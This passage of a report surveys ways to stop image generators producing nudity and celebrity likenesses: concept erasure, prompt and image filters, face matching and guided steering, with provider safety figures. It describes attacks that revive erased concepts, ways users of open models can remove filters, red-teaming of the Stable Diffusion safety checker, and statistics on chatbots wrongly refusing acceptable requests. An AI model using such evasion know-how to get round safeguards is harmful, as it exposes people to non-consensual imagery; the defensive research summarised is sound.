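| Model | Prediction with the prompt | After guidance at 7.5 |
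|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Edited, η = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Edited, η = 1 | −0.4 | −4.3 |
| Edited, η = 3 | −1.6 | −13.3 |

The word has no effect at η = 0, and at η = 1 it pushes the picture away from nudity exactly as strongly as it used to push towards it. This calculation relies on the prediction without a prompt staying at 0.2, which is only roughly true because the same weights produce both predictions.

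The training program keeps two copies of the network and freezes one. The other copy produces a half-finished picture from the word "nudity". The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture with and without the word, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. It then adjusts the unfrozen copy to bring its prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, with one picture each time.

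The developer therefore doesn't have to collect any pornography, which is a practical advantage. But it also means ESD works on whatever the original network associates with the chosen word. If other words, or an empty prompt, produce the same kind of picture, the target affects those cases only indirectly.

### Nudity without the word

Most I2P prompts that led to nude pictures didn't ask for them in obvious terms. Training only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the network, mainly changes how the network responds to particular words, so it does little when those words are absent. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues therefore trained the layers outside cross-attention, a version they call ESD-u.

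A named target, such as an artist's style, is different because it usually appears only when the prompt names it. For artists, ESD trains only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x). Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also made pictures in other artists' styles lose some of their character. With ESD-x, the loss was mostly limited to prompts that named Van Gogh.

A pair of detectors classed 35% of the original model's pictures for the sexual prompts in I2P as inappropriate. Erasing nudity at the same strength of η = 3 reduced this to 23% with ESD-x and 12% with ESD-u.

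The paper's strongest evidence is its comparison with data cleaning. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts from the I2P prompts. Version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 48% fewer. ESD-u produced 83% fewer and required a tiny fraction of the computation. However, version 2.0 was a newly trained model, so the filtering may not account for the whole difference between it and 1.4.

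Lu and colleagues later ran the same prompts but counted body parts, so one picture could count several times. Their totals also include armpits, bellies and feet, which make up more than half of the detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The right-hand column excludes those and male chests.

| Model | All detected parts | Buttocks, genitals and female breasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 743 | 320 |
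| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (less strictly filtered than 2.0) | 586 | 205 |
| ESD-u | 123 | 34 |
| MACE | 111 | 27 |

ESD-u keeps its advantage on both counts, with a reduction of 83% on the wide count and 89% on the narrow one. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) used the same prompts and found that ESD-u cut nudity by only 64%. That leaves about twice as much nudity as the original paper reported, even though the two papers share three authors.

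A developer can erase more by raising η, but the damage to unrelated images grows quickly. At η = 1, ESD-u removed 83% of the nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at η = 10 they were 92% and 34%.

Gandikota and colleagues also erased whole classes of object, with uneven results. A classifier recognised 99.6% of the original model's images of French horns and 0.4% of those made after erasure. For churches, recognition fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edit sometimes removed the crosses and left the building. Erasing nudity could fail in a similar way if an edit removes its most typical features and leaves less typical ones, although the church result doesn't prove that this happens.

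The paper also has some evidence that erasing a phrase affects its meaning as well as the exact wording. The researchers erased five descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, such as "A famous landmark of Paris", one at a time, and then asked for the tower by name. The original model drew it in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average, about half as often.

### Editing the weights in one calculation

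ESD changes the weights through many small steps. Some other methods calculate the new weights directly. In cross-attention, the network multiplies each word's encoding c by a matrix of weights to get that word's rows of K and V. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general form of a direct edit:

minimise ‖W·c_erase − W₀·c_target‖²

W₀ is the old matrix and W the new one. The new matrix should turn the encoding of "nudity" into whatever the old matrix produced for a harmless replacement. On its own, this condition would allow a matrix that ruins every other word. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues therefore added a second sum in their method, Unified Concept Editing:

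minimise Σ_E ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W·cⱼ − W₀·cⱼ‖²

E is the list of concepts to erase, and vᵢ\* is the old matrix's output for the replacement. P is the list of concepts to preserve, for which the output should stay as it was. To erase an artist, the researchers used "art" as the replacement. For nudity they used an empty prompt. The minimum has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ\*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ) · (Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

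Suppose each encoding is a single number, rather than the long list of numbers used in practice. The old weight is 1, the encoding of "nude" is 1, and the desired output for it is 0. With nothing to preserve, the new weight is 0 and the erasure is complete. If "life drawing" is then added to the preserved list, with an encoding that is also 1 and an output that should stay at 1, the new weight becomes (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5. This erases only half of the nudity and spoils half of the life drawing. Longer encodings let the matrix treat two words differently, but words with similar meanings have similar encodings, so erasing one still conflicts with preserving the other.

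The edit takes less than a minute and can cover many concepts at once. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased up to 100 artists with little loss of picture quality, but quality fell sharply at 500. They suggest that the model needs a minimum number of artists to draw well.

The method is weaker on nudity, which it cut by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u in the same test. The paper attributes the difference to the method editing only the cross-attention layers, which is insufficient because nudity depends too little on the prompt.

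### A hundred celebrities at once

A provider that wants to keep real people out of its pictures may have a long list of names to erase. Lu and colleagues designed MACE (short for "mass concept erasure") to handle such lists. They began by noting that erasing a name can fail because the text encoder mixes information between words, which leaves part of the name's meaning in the words around it. In one demonstration, they replaced the encoding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

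MACE deals with these neighbouring words before the name. It applies a direct calculation like the one above to the rest of the prompt. In "a photo of Bill Clinton on a beach", for instance, "photo" and "beach" should produce the same K and V rows as they would in "a photo of a person on a beach".

To erase the name itself, MACE trains a small add-on for each person, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A LoRA changes a large matrix by adding the product of two thin ones, so training adjusts far fewer numbers. MACE generates eight pictures of the person and uses separate software to outline the relevant region. It then trains the LoRA for 50 steps to weaken the attention between that region and the name. Another direct calculation merges all the LoRAs into one set of weights.

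Shared names cause a further problem, because erasing Bill Clinton should not affect images of Bill Murray. In the early steps of generation, a portrait could still become almost anyone. Lu and colleagues therefore concentrated the training on later steps, when portraits of the two men have already diverged.

The MACE paper tested its method on 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew well enough for an automatic celebrity detector to recognise. It erased 100 of them from the model and tried to preserve the model's ability to draw the other 100. It also tested versions of MACE with some parts removed.

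| Version | Erased celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Neighbouring words only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
| With LoRAs, merged by simple averaging | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| With LoRAs, merged by calculation | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full MACE, with training on later steps | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The version of MACE with averaged LoRAs erased its targets almost perfectly but lost about two-thirds of the celebrities it was supposed to keep. A test of only the erased faces would have ranked it first. Full MACE did far better overall, though its combined score still fell as the list grew from 10 names to 100. Lu and colleagues warn that erasing thousands of concepts could be a problem, and a realistic list of public figures would easily include that many.

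Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, were concerned with reuse. Rules on content change, and a popular open model has many fine-tuned descendants, so a developer might have to repeat the same erasure for each of them. They trained a small adapter for each concept, which adds a correction to a layer's normal output:

y = W·x + (rᵀx)·v

The trained vector r measures how strongly the input x matches the concept, and v is the correction the match triggers. Each adapter increases the model's size by at least 0.05% and can work on related models without retraining.

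Supplying the adapter as a separate file partly defeats the purpose of erasure, because a user can leave it out as easily as a filter. A developer could permanently merge the basic correction into the model's weights, W. But Lyu and colleagues also vary the correction's strength with each prompt to protect harmless requests, and a fixed change to W can't do that.

### Training against rewordings

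Researchers usually measure how well an erasure holds by the attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that bring the erased concept back. In *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used altered prompts to attack a model from which ESD had erased nudity, and 73.24% of the attacks succeeded.

Their remedy was adversarial training, an established way of hardening image classifiers. One part of the program searches for wording close to the original concept that best revives it in the current model. Another part then erases that wording:

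minimise L(θ, c\*), where c\* is the most effective nearby wording against θ

θ stands for the model's weights and L for an erasure loss such as ESD's. After each change to the weights the search begins again, because the old wording may no longer be the most effective one.

Added directly to ESD, this lowered the attack success rate to 43.48%, but it also damaged ordinary pictures. A common measure of quality is FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures on which lower is better. It rose from 18.18 for plain ESD to 26.48, against 16.7 for the unedited model. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESD's loss gives the network no reason to preserve anything else, so they added one:

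γ · ‖ε(x, c̃) − ε\*(x, c̃)‖²

c̃ is a prompt from a list of ordinary requests, and γ sets how much they count. The term penalises the edited model whenever its prediction for an ordinary request drifts from the original's. The researchers also moved the training from the denoising network to the text encoder, which gave them more robustness for less loss of quality. They call the finished method AdvUnlearn, and other generators can use its hardened text encoder as a replacement part.

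STEREO, a method from 2025, likewise alternates between searching for ways to revive the concept and erasing what the search finds. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six attacks that work through prompts or their encodings. None recovered nudity more than 1.1% of the time. According to *SuMa* (2025), that robustness comes with lower image quality. SuMa instead maps the whole range of encodings that produce the target onto those of a close neighbour, so a garbage truck becomes a semi-trailer truck and the rest of the picture is less likely to change.

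Erasure has also become faster. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents S-GRACE, an adversarial method that erases a concept in four minutes. It uses the text encoder's similarity measure to guide the search and to choose a replacement for the erased concept. The paper describes the design as heuristic, without a clear causal theory, and reports that one known attack still works against it.

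### Erasing from pictures instead of words

Adversarial training of this kind covers different ways of asking for a concept, but Xiang and colleagues argue that it can leave the model able to draw that concept. They point to a seventh attack, which uses no text and recovered nudity from the STEREO model 47.5% of the time. Their own method, VisualErase, trains on pairs of pictures. For nudity, they took 109 pictures and used an editing program to add clothes to each one, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. For Taylor Swift, they made 50 pairs in which the edited version has an invented person's face.

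The training target follows from the way diffusion models add noise. The program encodes the source picture as z and mixes it with noise ε to get z_t = αz + σε, where α and σ are the shares of picture and noise. If the network predicts the noise as ε̂, its implied estimate of the clean picture is (z_t − σε̂)/α. Xiang and colleagues want that estimate to equal the edited picture, z_ref, so they solve for the prediction that would make it so:

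ε_target = (z_t − α·z_ref) / σ

Suppose α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. A point with value 1.0 in the nude picture and noise of 0.5 becomes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. If the same point should be 0.25 in the clothed picture, the target is (1.1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.5. The network therefore learns to predict noise of 1.5 instead of the true 0.5, and the difference is exactly the amount that turns the nude picture into the clothed one.

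VisualErase trains the network towards this target both with the prompt and with an empty prompt, whereas ESD's target covers only the prediction with the prompt. When Xiang and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by training with the prompt alone, the text-free attack still recovered the style in 66% of cases. When they trained with both, the attack recovered it in none.

With ordinary prompts for Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector recognised her in all of the original model's pictures and in none of the edited model's. The most successful of the seven attacks had a success rate of 8% for her and 0.1% for nudity. Xiang and colleagues judged that none of the eight pictures the detector flagged in three of the text-based attacks on her likeness resembled her.

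These are the best erasure figures of any method in the comparison, but the method's own designers ran the test, using a 2022 model and a single celebrity. None of the seven attacks retrained the weights. Someone who has downloaded a model can do that, so the tests don't settle the 2023 claim.

### Newer generators and video

Most of the evidence for erasure comes from the first generation of Stable Diffusion. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 22 earlier methods and the models that researchers have tested each one on or published code for. Nineteen cover Stable Diffusion 1, but only five cover FLUX, a newer family of open models, and only one covers Stable Diffusion 3.

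| Method | What it changes | Model families covered |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoising network, inside or outside cross-attention | Stable Diffusion 1, SDXL, FLUX |
| Unified Concept Editing | Cross-attention matrices for K and V | Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, SDXL, FLUX |
| MACE | Cross-attention matrices for K and V | Stable Diffusion 1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Stable Diffusion 1 |

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and process text and picture in separate streams before combining them. Some newer generators, including Z-Image and HunyuanImage-3.0, put both into one sequence that passes through the same weights. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, found that older erasure methods make such models produce only noise. These models have no separate cross-attention layers to edit, and changing how the shared weights handle a word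 also changes how they handle the picture.

They first tried the simplest remedy, which was to find the unwanted word in the prompt and cut the picture's attention to it. This removed the concept, but it stopped working after slight changes to the prompt. Their full method adds a trained correction ΔW that applies only to the text part of the sequence:

- picture part: H_img · W
- text part: H_txt · (W + ΔW)

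H stands for the numbers entering the layer. The training target for ΔW is ESD's formula with velocities in place of noise predictions, because these generators predict a velocity. This is the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should move towards a clean one. Another part of the program monitors damage to unrelated concepts and limits the erasure when that damage exceeds a set tolerance.

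This keeps the generator working, but the original W has to stay in the file because the model needs it to process the picture. The concept is therefore removed only from the model's handling of text, and the weights that draw the picture are unchanged.

The same goes for methods that edit only the text encoder. The latest is Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, which pairs prompts such as "a topless woman in garden" with harmless counterparts such as "a woman in summer dress in garden". A second network tries to tell the two kinds of encoding apart, and the text encoder trains until it can't. The training takes seconds. Farashah and colleagues also prove a limit on what can get through:

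R(concept prompts) ≤ R(harmless prompts) + ½·d

R is the probability that the picture shows the concept, and d measures how well the best classifier of a given type can distinguish the two sets of encodings, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time and d is 0.1, prompts for nudity produce it at most 6% of the time. The guarantee applies to the average over a given collection of prompts, so it doesn't cover a user who searches for exceptions. TEA had the lowest attack success rate of the methods its paper compared on Stable Diffusion 3.5. On an open model, though, its protection lasts only while the edited encoder stays attached to the generator.

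Li and colleagues' method, CeFlune, is more general. It compares how each part of a network responds to a prompt for the concept and to an empty prompt, then retrains the parts that respond most strongly. Because it doesn't depend on a particular network layout, they could apply it to all five model families they list, from Stable Diffusion 1 to FLUX.

Choosing where to intervene is also a problem for video generators. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, found that different concepts stand out most clearly at different depths of the text encoder, and trained a program to find the best layer for each. On Wan2.2-5B, an open video model, their method reduced the appearance of a French horn from 70.4% to 7.8%, compared with 26.8% for the best earlier method. The method subtracts the concept while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so although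 the paper calls it erasure, users of an open model could switch it off like any other filter. Other researchers retrain video models to remove concepts, at a greater risk of disturbing related material.

### Erasure in released models

Alibaba staff co-wrote the paper on adapters, Intel staff co-wrote AdvUnlearn, and one of TEA's authors works at Google Research. But these affiliations are weak evidence of what the companies use in their products. In late 2023, Lyu and colleagues still described erasure as an academic technique. The safeguards they listed for OpenAI's DALL·E 3 were data cleaning, blocked words, a language model that screened and rewrote prompts, and detectors that checked finished images.

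The provider of a hosted model needs erasure less, because users can't switch off its filters. Erasure is most useful to a developer about to publish weights for the first time. Gandikota and colleagues released their edited versions of Stable Diffusion, but the unedited model was already public, so anyone who wanted nudity could use that instead.

It is hard to tell from a model's output whether its developer used erasure. A model that draws naked bodies badly may have had the concept erased, or it may have seen few such pictures in training. Outsiders could compare the result with the research only if the developer disclosed that it used erasure, which concepts it erased and which attacks it tried.

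## The case for filters around the model

Filters don't change the model's weights, so any picture that passes them is the same one the generator would have made without them. Erasure can't guarantee this. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at their strongest setting, a classifier's accuracy on the model's pictures of ordinary objects fell by about a third.

A filter can also enforce rules about combinations. A provider may want to allow pictures of a prime minister and nudes in the style of an old master, but block nude pictures of the prime minister. A filter can allow each subject alone and block the combination, whereas erasing either concept would also remove harmless pictures. OpenAI moved towards rules of this kind with GPT-4o. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by its head of model behaviour, writing as reservoirsamples, describes a shift from blanket refusals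 to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

Filters let one model serve customers who need different rules. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three levels of strictness for its Imagen generators, and a separate setting that allows people of all ages, adults only or no people. OpenAI has stricter limits for users it believes are under 18. An edit to the weights would apply to everyone, and reversing it would mean replacing the model, whereas a provider can change a filter's threshold or written policy within hours.

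Filters also produce records of what they block. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists numbered codes for blocked material in categories such as "Sexual" and "Celebrity", and most categories have different codes for prompts and finished pictures. A customer can count the blocks in each category and report mistakes. A model with a concept erased draws something else, so the provider may never learn what the user wanted.

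### Checking the request

The simplest filter compares each prompt with a list of banned words and names. This takes almost no computation, and anyone who can read the list can see why it blocked a prompt. Adding a name takes seconds. But a list that bans "breast" also blocks an oncologist's request for a diagram, and any list misses wording that nobody thought to include. A list of rude words, for example, would miss most I2P prompts.

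A classifier learns from labelled examples to give each prompt a score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes one that accepts text and pictures and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm. OpenAI offers it free to developers. Suppose such a classifier scores a request for a medical drawing at 0.4 for sexual content and a request for pornography at 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 would block only the pornography, while 0.3 would block both. Google's filters also use confidence scores, but Google Cloud reports a score for health content without filtering on it.

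A language model can judge a prompt against the provider's written policy, so the provider may be able to change a rule by rewriting a paragraph, without new training examples. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two drawbacks of this approach: a classifier trained for the purpose may do better on complex risks, and reasoning through a policy takes time and computing power. OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its reasoning model should assess. It sometimes runs the assessment in the background and intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem. Intervening late gives weaker protection for images, because a user may already have saved the file.

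Some systems rewrite the request instead of refusing it. A user who asks for a nude might get a clothed figure. This helps when the nudity was incidental, but it can confuse users when the system doesn't tell them what it changed.

### Checking an uploaded photograph

Services that accept uploads, as Grok did, need to examine the photograph as well as the prompt.

Filters detect known child sexual abuse material by hash matching, which reduces each picture to a short digital fingerprint and checks it against a library of fingerprints from confirmed material. This method can't detect new pictures. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes pairing it with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, that looks for uncatalogued material. When the GPT-4o image generator launched, OpenAI rejected confirmed matches, reported them to the US National Center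 for Missing & Exploited Children, and banned the associated accounts.

OpenAI also built a classifier that sorts uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit photographs of children. In a test on nearly 4,000 pictures, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children but only 78% of the photorealistic adults. One in five of the pictures it labelled "child" showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs.

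In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI later added a check that covers the uploaded picture and the prompt together. A holiday photograph is harmless by itself, and so is a request for a swimsuit, which might come from a shop that sells them, but together they may amount to undressing a stranger. The check still can't establish whether the woman in the photograph consented.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the specialised classifiers work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial products that detect new child abuse material. It argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses, because the market is small and possessing the test data is illegal.

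### Recognising a famous face

Face matching can block a celebrity's likeness when the prompt describes her without naming her, or when the user uploads her photograph, which a blocklist of names can't do. A neural network turns each face into a set of numbers, and is trained to produce similar numbers for photographs of the same person. The filter compares the numbers for the face in a new picture with those stored for the people it protects, and blocks the picture if any match is close enough.

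Google Cloud's "Celebrity" filter checks both prompts and finished pictures for photorealistic depictions of celebrities, but the company does not explain how the filter recognises them. The filter is evidently not a blanket ban, because Google Cloud says its adults-only setting includes celebrities.

A face filter makes more false matches as its list of protected people grows. Suppose the list has 10,000 people and the filter wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons. The filter compares each portrait with all 10,000 faces, so a portrait of anyone not on the list has about a 1% chance of a false match. Out of a million such portraits, the filter would wrongly block about 10,000.

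A more serious objection is that the provider has to hold biometric data, and a leaked face template is harder to replace than a password. European law gives special protection to face data used to identify people, and Illinois lets people sue companies that collect it without written consent.

Supporters of filters can reply that blocking the most serious abuse doesn't require identifying anyone. A provider can refuse to undress any real person using only a classifier like OpenAI's, which distinguishes a photographed adult from a drawing without knowing who the adult is. Face matching would be necessary only for non-sexual likenesses, and the provider could limit its list to public figures or people who ask for protection. This answers much of the objection for famous people, but a private person would still have to give her face data to every company she wanted to stop from generating her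 likeness.

### The first Stable Diffusion safety checker

Filters on finished pictures used to be much cruder than they are now. The checker that came with Stable Diffusion in August 2022 used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and text into lists of numbers. CLIP's training gives a picture and a fitting caption similar lists, so a nude picture should end up close to the word "nudity". The checker compared each finished picture with 17 fixed concepts and blacked it out if, for any concept i,

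v · cᵢ / (‖v‖ ‖cᵢ‖) > tᵢ

Here v is the picture's list, cᵢ is the concept's list and tᵢ is that concept's threshold. The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the threshold were 0.20, for example, the checker would black out a picture that scored 0.23 and pass one that scored 0.19. If a picture came close to any of three further "special care" concepts, the checker lowered all 17 thresholds.

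The developers published the concepts only as numbers. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the words behind them, recovering 15 of the 17 exactly and finding near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 were about sex or nudity. The special care concepts all described children, but the main list covered only sexual content, so the checker let through violent pictures of children and other gore. It also didn't restrict realistic pictures of real people. It was unreliable even for sexual content, and one request for a sexual picture got past it about half the time.

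The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently placed pictures of Trump near the forbidden concepts, which would be hard to predict from a list of sexual words.

The gaps in coverage would have been easy to fix, because adding a concept for gore required no retraining. But developers who built on Stable Diffusion had no documentation of these gaps. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" under several of its headings. The filter's developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words for the blocked concepts to limit people's exposure to explicit terms.

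Newer image classifiers can take a written policy as input along with the picture. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes one that returns the probability that the picture violates the policy. A provider can inspect and reword the policy, although the classifier may still apply it badly.

### Steering away during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion, the guidance method from Schramowski and colleagues, changes the image during generation. It leaves the model's weights untouched, as a filter does, and anyone who runs the code can switch it off. It also resembles erasure, because it makes the generator produce a different image instead of blocking the result. The method relies on what the model has learned about nudity from its training data, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such images from that data.

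The method subtracts a safety term γ from the difference that the prompt makes to the prediction:

γ = μ · [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

As before, z is the noisy grid. S is a written list of 20 unwanted things, including "nudity", "blood" and "weapons", which a provider can edit as ordinary text. The bracket is the direction in which that list would push the picture. The multiplier μ determines where to push back:

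- μ = min(1, |s_S · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, S)]|) wherever ε(z, c) − ε(z, S) < λ
- μ = 0 everywhere else

Here c is the prompt, λ the threshold and s_S the safety scale. (The paper prints "max" in the first line, but its explanation describes a cap at 1, which requires "min".)

For example, the network might predict 0.20 at one point without a prompt, 0.24 with the user's prompt and 0.26 with the safety list. At the medium setting, the threshold λ is 0.01 and the scale s_S is 1,000. The difference 0.24 − 0.26 = −0.02 is below the threshold, and the large scale brings μ to its cap of 1, so γ is 0.26 − 0.20 = 0.06. With ordinary guidance at 7.5, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.24 − 0.20 − 0.06) = 0.05, instead of 0.50 without the safety term. If the prediction with the safety list had been 0.21, the difference would have been 0.03, above the threshold, and the result would have stayed at 0.50.

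Two further controls limit unnecessary changes to the image. One delays the correction for a number of denoising steps so that the composition can form first. The other is a momentum term, which strengthens corrections that keep the same direction from step to step. Schramowski and colleagues proposed four combinations of settings and tested them on I2P with ten images per prompt.

| Setting | Steps before it starts | s_S | λ | Inappropriate, all prompts | Inappropriate, sexual prompts |
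|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | – | – | – | 39% | 35% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 23% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 14% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 9% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 6% |

The weak setting tends to remove nudity from plainly pornographic pictures but may leave it in an oil painting. That might suit an adult artist but would be wrong for a four-year-old. At the maximum setting, the threshold excludes almost nothing and the correction starts immediately, so the whole picture can change.

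The method also works on prompts that a request filter would have little reason to stop. Schramowski and colleagues generated pictures from the word "body" preceded by each of 50 nationalities. With "Japanese", over 75% of the pictures showed exposed genitals, compared with an average of 35% across all nationalities. The strong setting reduced these figures to 12% and about 9%.

The evidence on picture quality is mixed. FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones, worsened from 14.43 with the method off to 18.76 at the maximum setting. In a user study, about 63% of judgements rated the steered picture as equal or better in quality. Schramowski and colleagues take this as a slight preference for their method, but the figure includes ties. If ties were common, users may have preferred the original picture more often than the steered one.

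Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, object to combining so many harms into one direction. Mild steering may leave the unwanted content in place, and strong steering distorts harmless parts of the picture. Their method splits sexual content into groups such as naked bodies and sexual acts, finds the region where each appears, and steers that region towards a safe replacement:

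ε̃ = ε̂ + s_h · Σ M_f · (d_f,safe − d_f,harm)

ε̂ is the ordinary guided prediction and s_h sets the strength. For each group f, M_f marks the region, and the two d terms are the directions for, say, "clothed person" and "naked body". The method begins steering only when the prompt is pushing the picture in roughly the same direction as the unwanted concept. Kil and colleagues also found that yes-or-no detectors often classify meaningless noise as safe, so a method that wrecks the picture can get an excellent safety score.

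Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, intervene earlier, in the encoded prompt. They estimate how strongly a prompt contains a concept, from 0 to 1, and subtract the concept in that proportion:

e′ = e − ρ · (e_concept − e_neutral)

The encoded prompt is e, the estimate is ρ, and e_neutral is the encoding of an empty prompt. When ρ = 0, the prompt is unchanged. The provider can also log ρ as a warning that someone may be asking for forbidden material. Since a model can draw a concept that the prompt no longer contains, an optional detector checks the first picture. If it finds the concept, it triggers a stronger subtraction and a second attempt. In the test of explicit content, a single instance remained. Both papers call their methods erasure, but neither method changes the model's weights.

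### What hosted providers report

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In March 2025, it tested GPT-4o's image generator with filters on prompts and pictures, and then with refusals by the chatbot as well. It probed the system's rules with two sets of prompts, one from hired testers and one generated automatically, and used a third set to reflect everyday use. The table shows OpenAI's scores converted into failure rates.

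| Test | Safeguards | Forbidden output | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' prompts, all topics | Filters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| | Filters and chatbot | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Testers' prompts, erotic content | Filters | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| | Filters and chatbot | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| Generated prompts, erotic content | Filters | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| | Filters and chatbot | 0.8% | 14.1% |
| Everyday prompts, all topics | Filters | 7.1% | 0.4% |
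| | Filters and chatbot | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the chatbot's refusals cut forbidden output by about a third but more than doubled wrongful refusals. That is a poor trade-off unless the extra pictures the chatbot stopped were especially harmful. Wrongful refusals were much rarer on everyday prompts, few of which come near the limits of the rules. Forbidden output was more common on everyday prompts than in the adversarial tests, and OpenAI does not explain why.

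"Acceptable" means acceptable under OpenAI's policy. If the policy forbids a lawful erotic drawing, refusing it counts as correct, so these rates understate what a critic of the policy would call over-blocking.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) provides data for comparing the layers. OpenAI ran 3,112 adversarial prompts, and an automatic grader judged that 685 of the resulting pictures broke the rules. OpenAI then checked which of those 685 each layer would have caught. It did the same for "thinking mode", in which the model reasons about a request before drawing and has learned to turn unsafe requests into safe ones.

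| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by the picture layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that got through, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The filters catch a much smaller share of forbidden images in thinking mode, but the user is about equally safe because the model generates far fewer of them. Those it still generates are probably harder to catch. Catch rate alone is therefore a bad way to compare two products.

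The figures also support using several layers. In standard mode, the picture layer missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the prompt layer caught 60 of them. If the layers failed independently, 2.9% of forbidden pictures would escape both (12.7% × 22.8%). The actual figure was 3.9%, so the layers share some weaknesses, but not many.

Progress since then is harder to establish. In OpenAI's card for Images 2.5, the share of sexual prompts that produced a forbidden picture fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, but OpenAI reports that none of the changes in this rate was statistically significant. The percentages fit a set of 193 sexual prompts, which would mean a drop from four pictures to one. The same card lists an overall failure rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, almost twice the 0.87% in the earlier card, which suggests that the rate depends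 heavily on the test. Neither card includes a rate of wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether the newer filters are more accurate or simply stricter.

Google publishes fewer figures. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model performed as well as or better than Imagen 3 in safety tests, but gives no numbers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) list safety filtering and data filtering among the safeguards, but don't give catch rates or refusal rates.

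In an independent test on the T2ISafety benchmark, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that 52% of results from Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) were safe, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. The scores include violent and disturbing content, on which both models did badly, so they are not rates for nudity. Nano Banana Pro tended to alter prompts to make the picture milder, while Seedream either blocked a request or let through something highly toxic. A generator that depends on blocking has little other protection when its filter misses a request.

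### Innocent prompts and deleted filters

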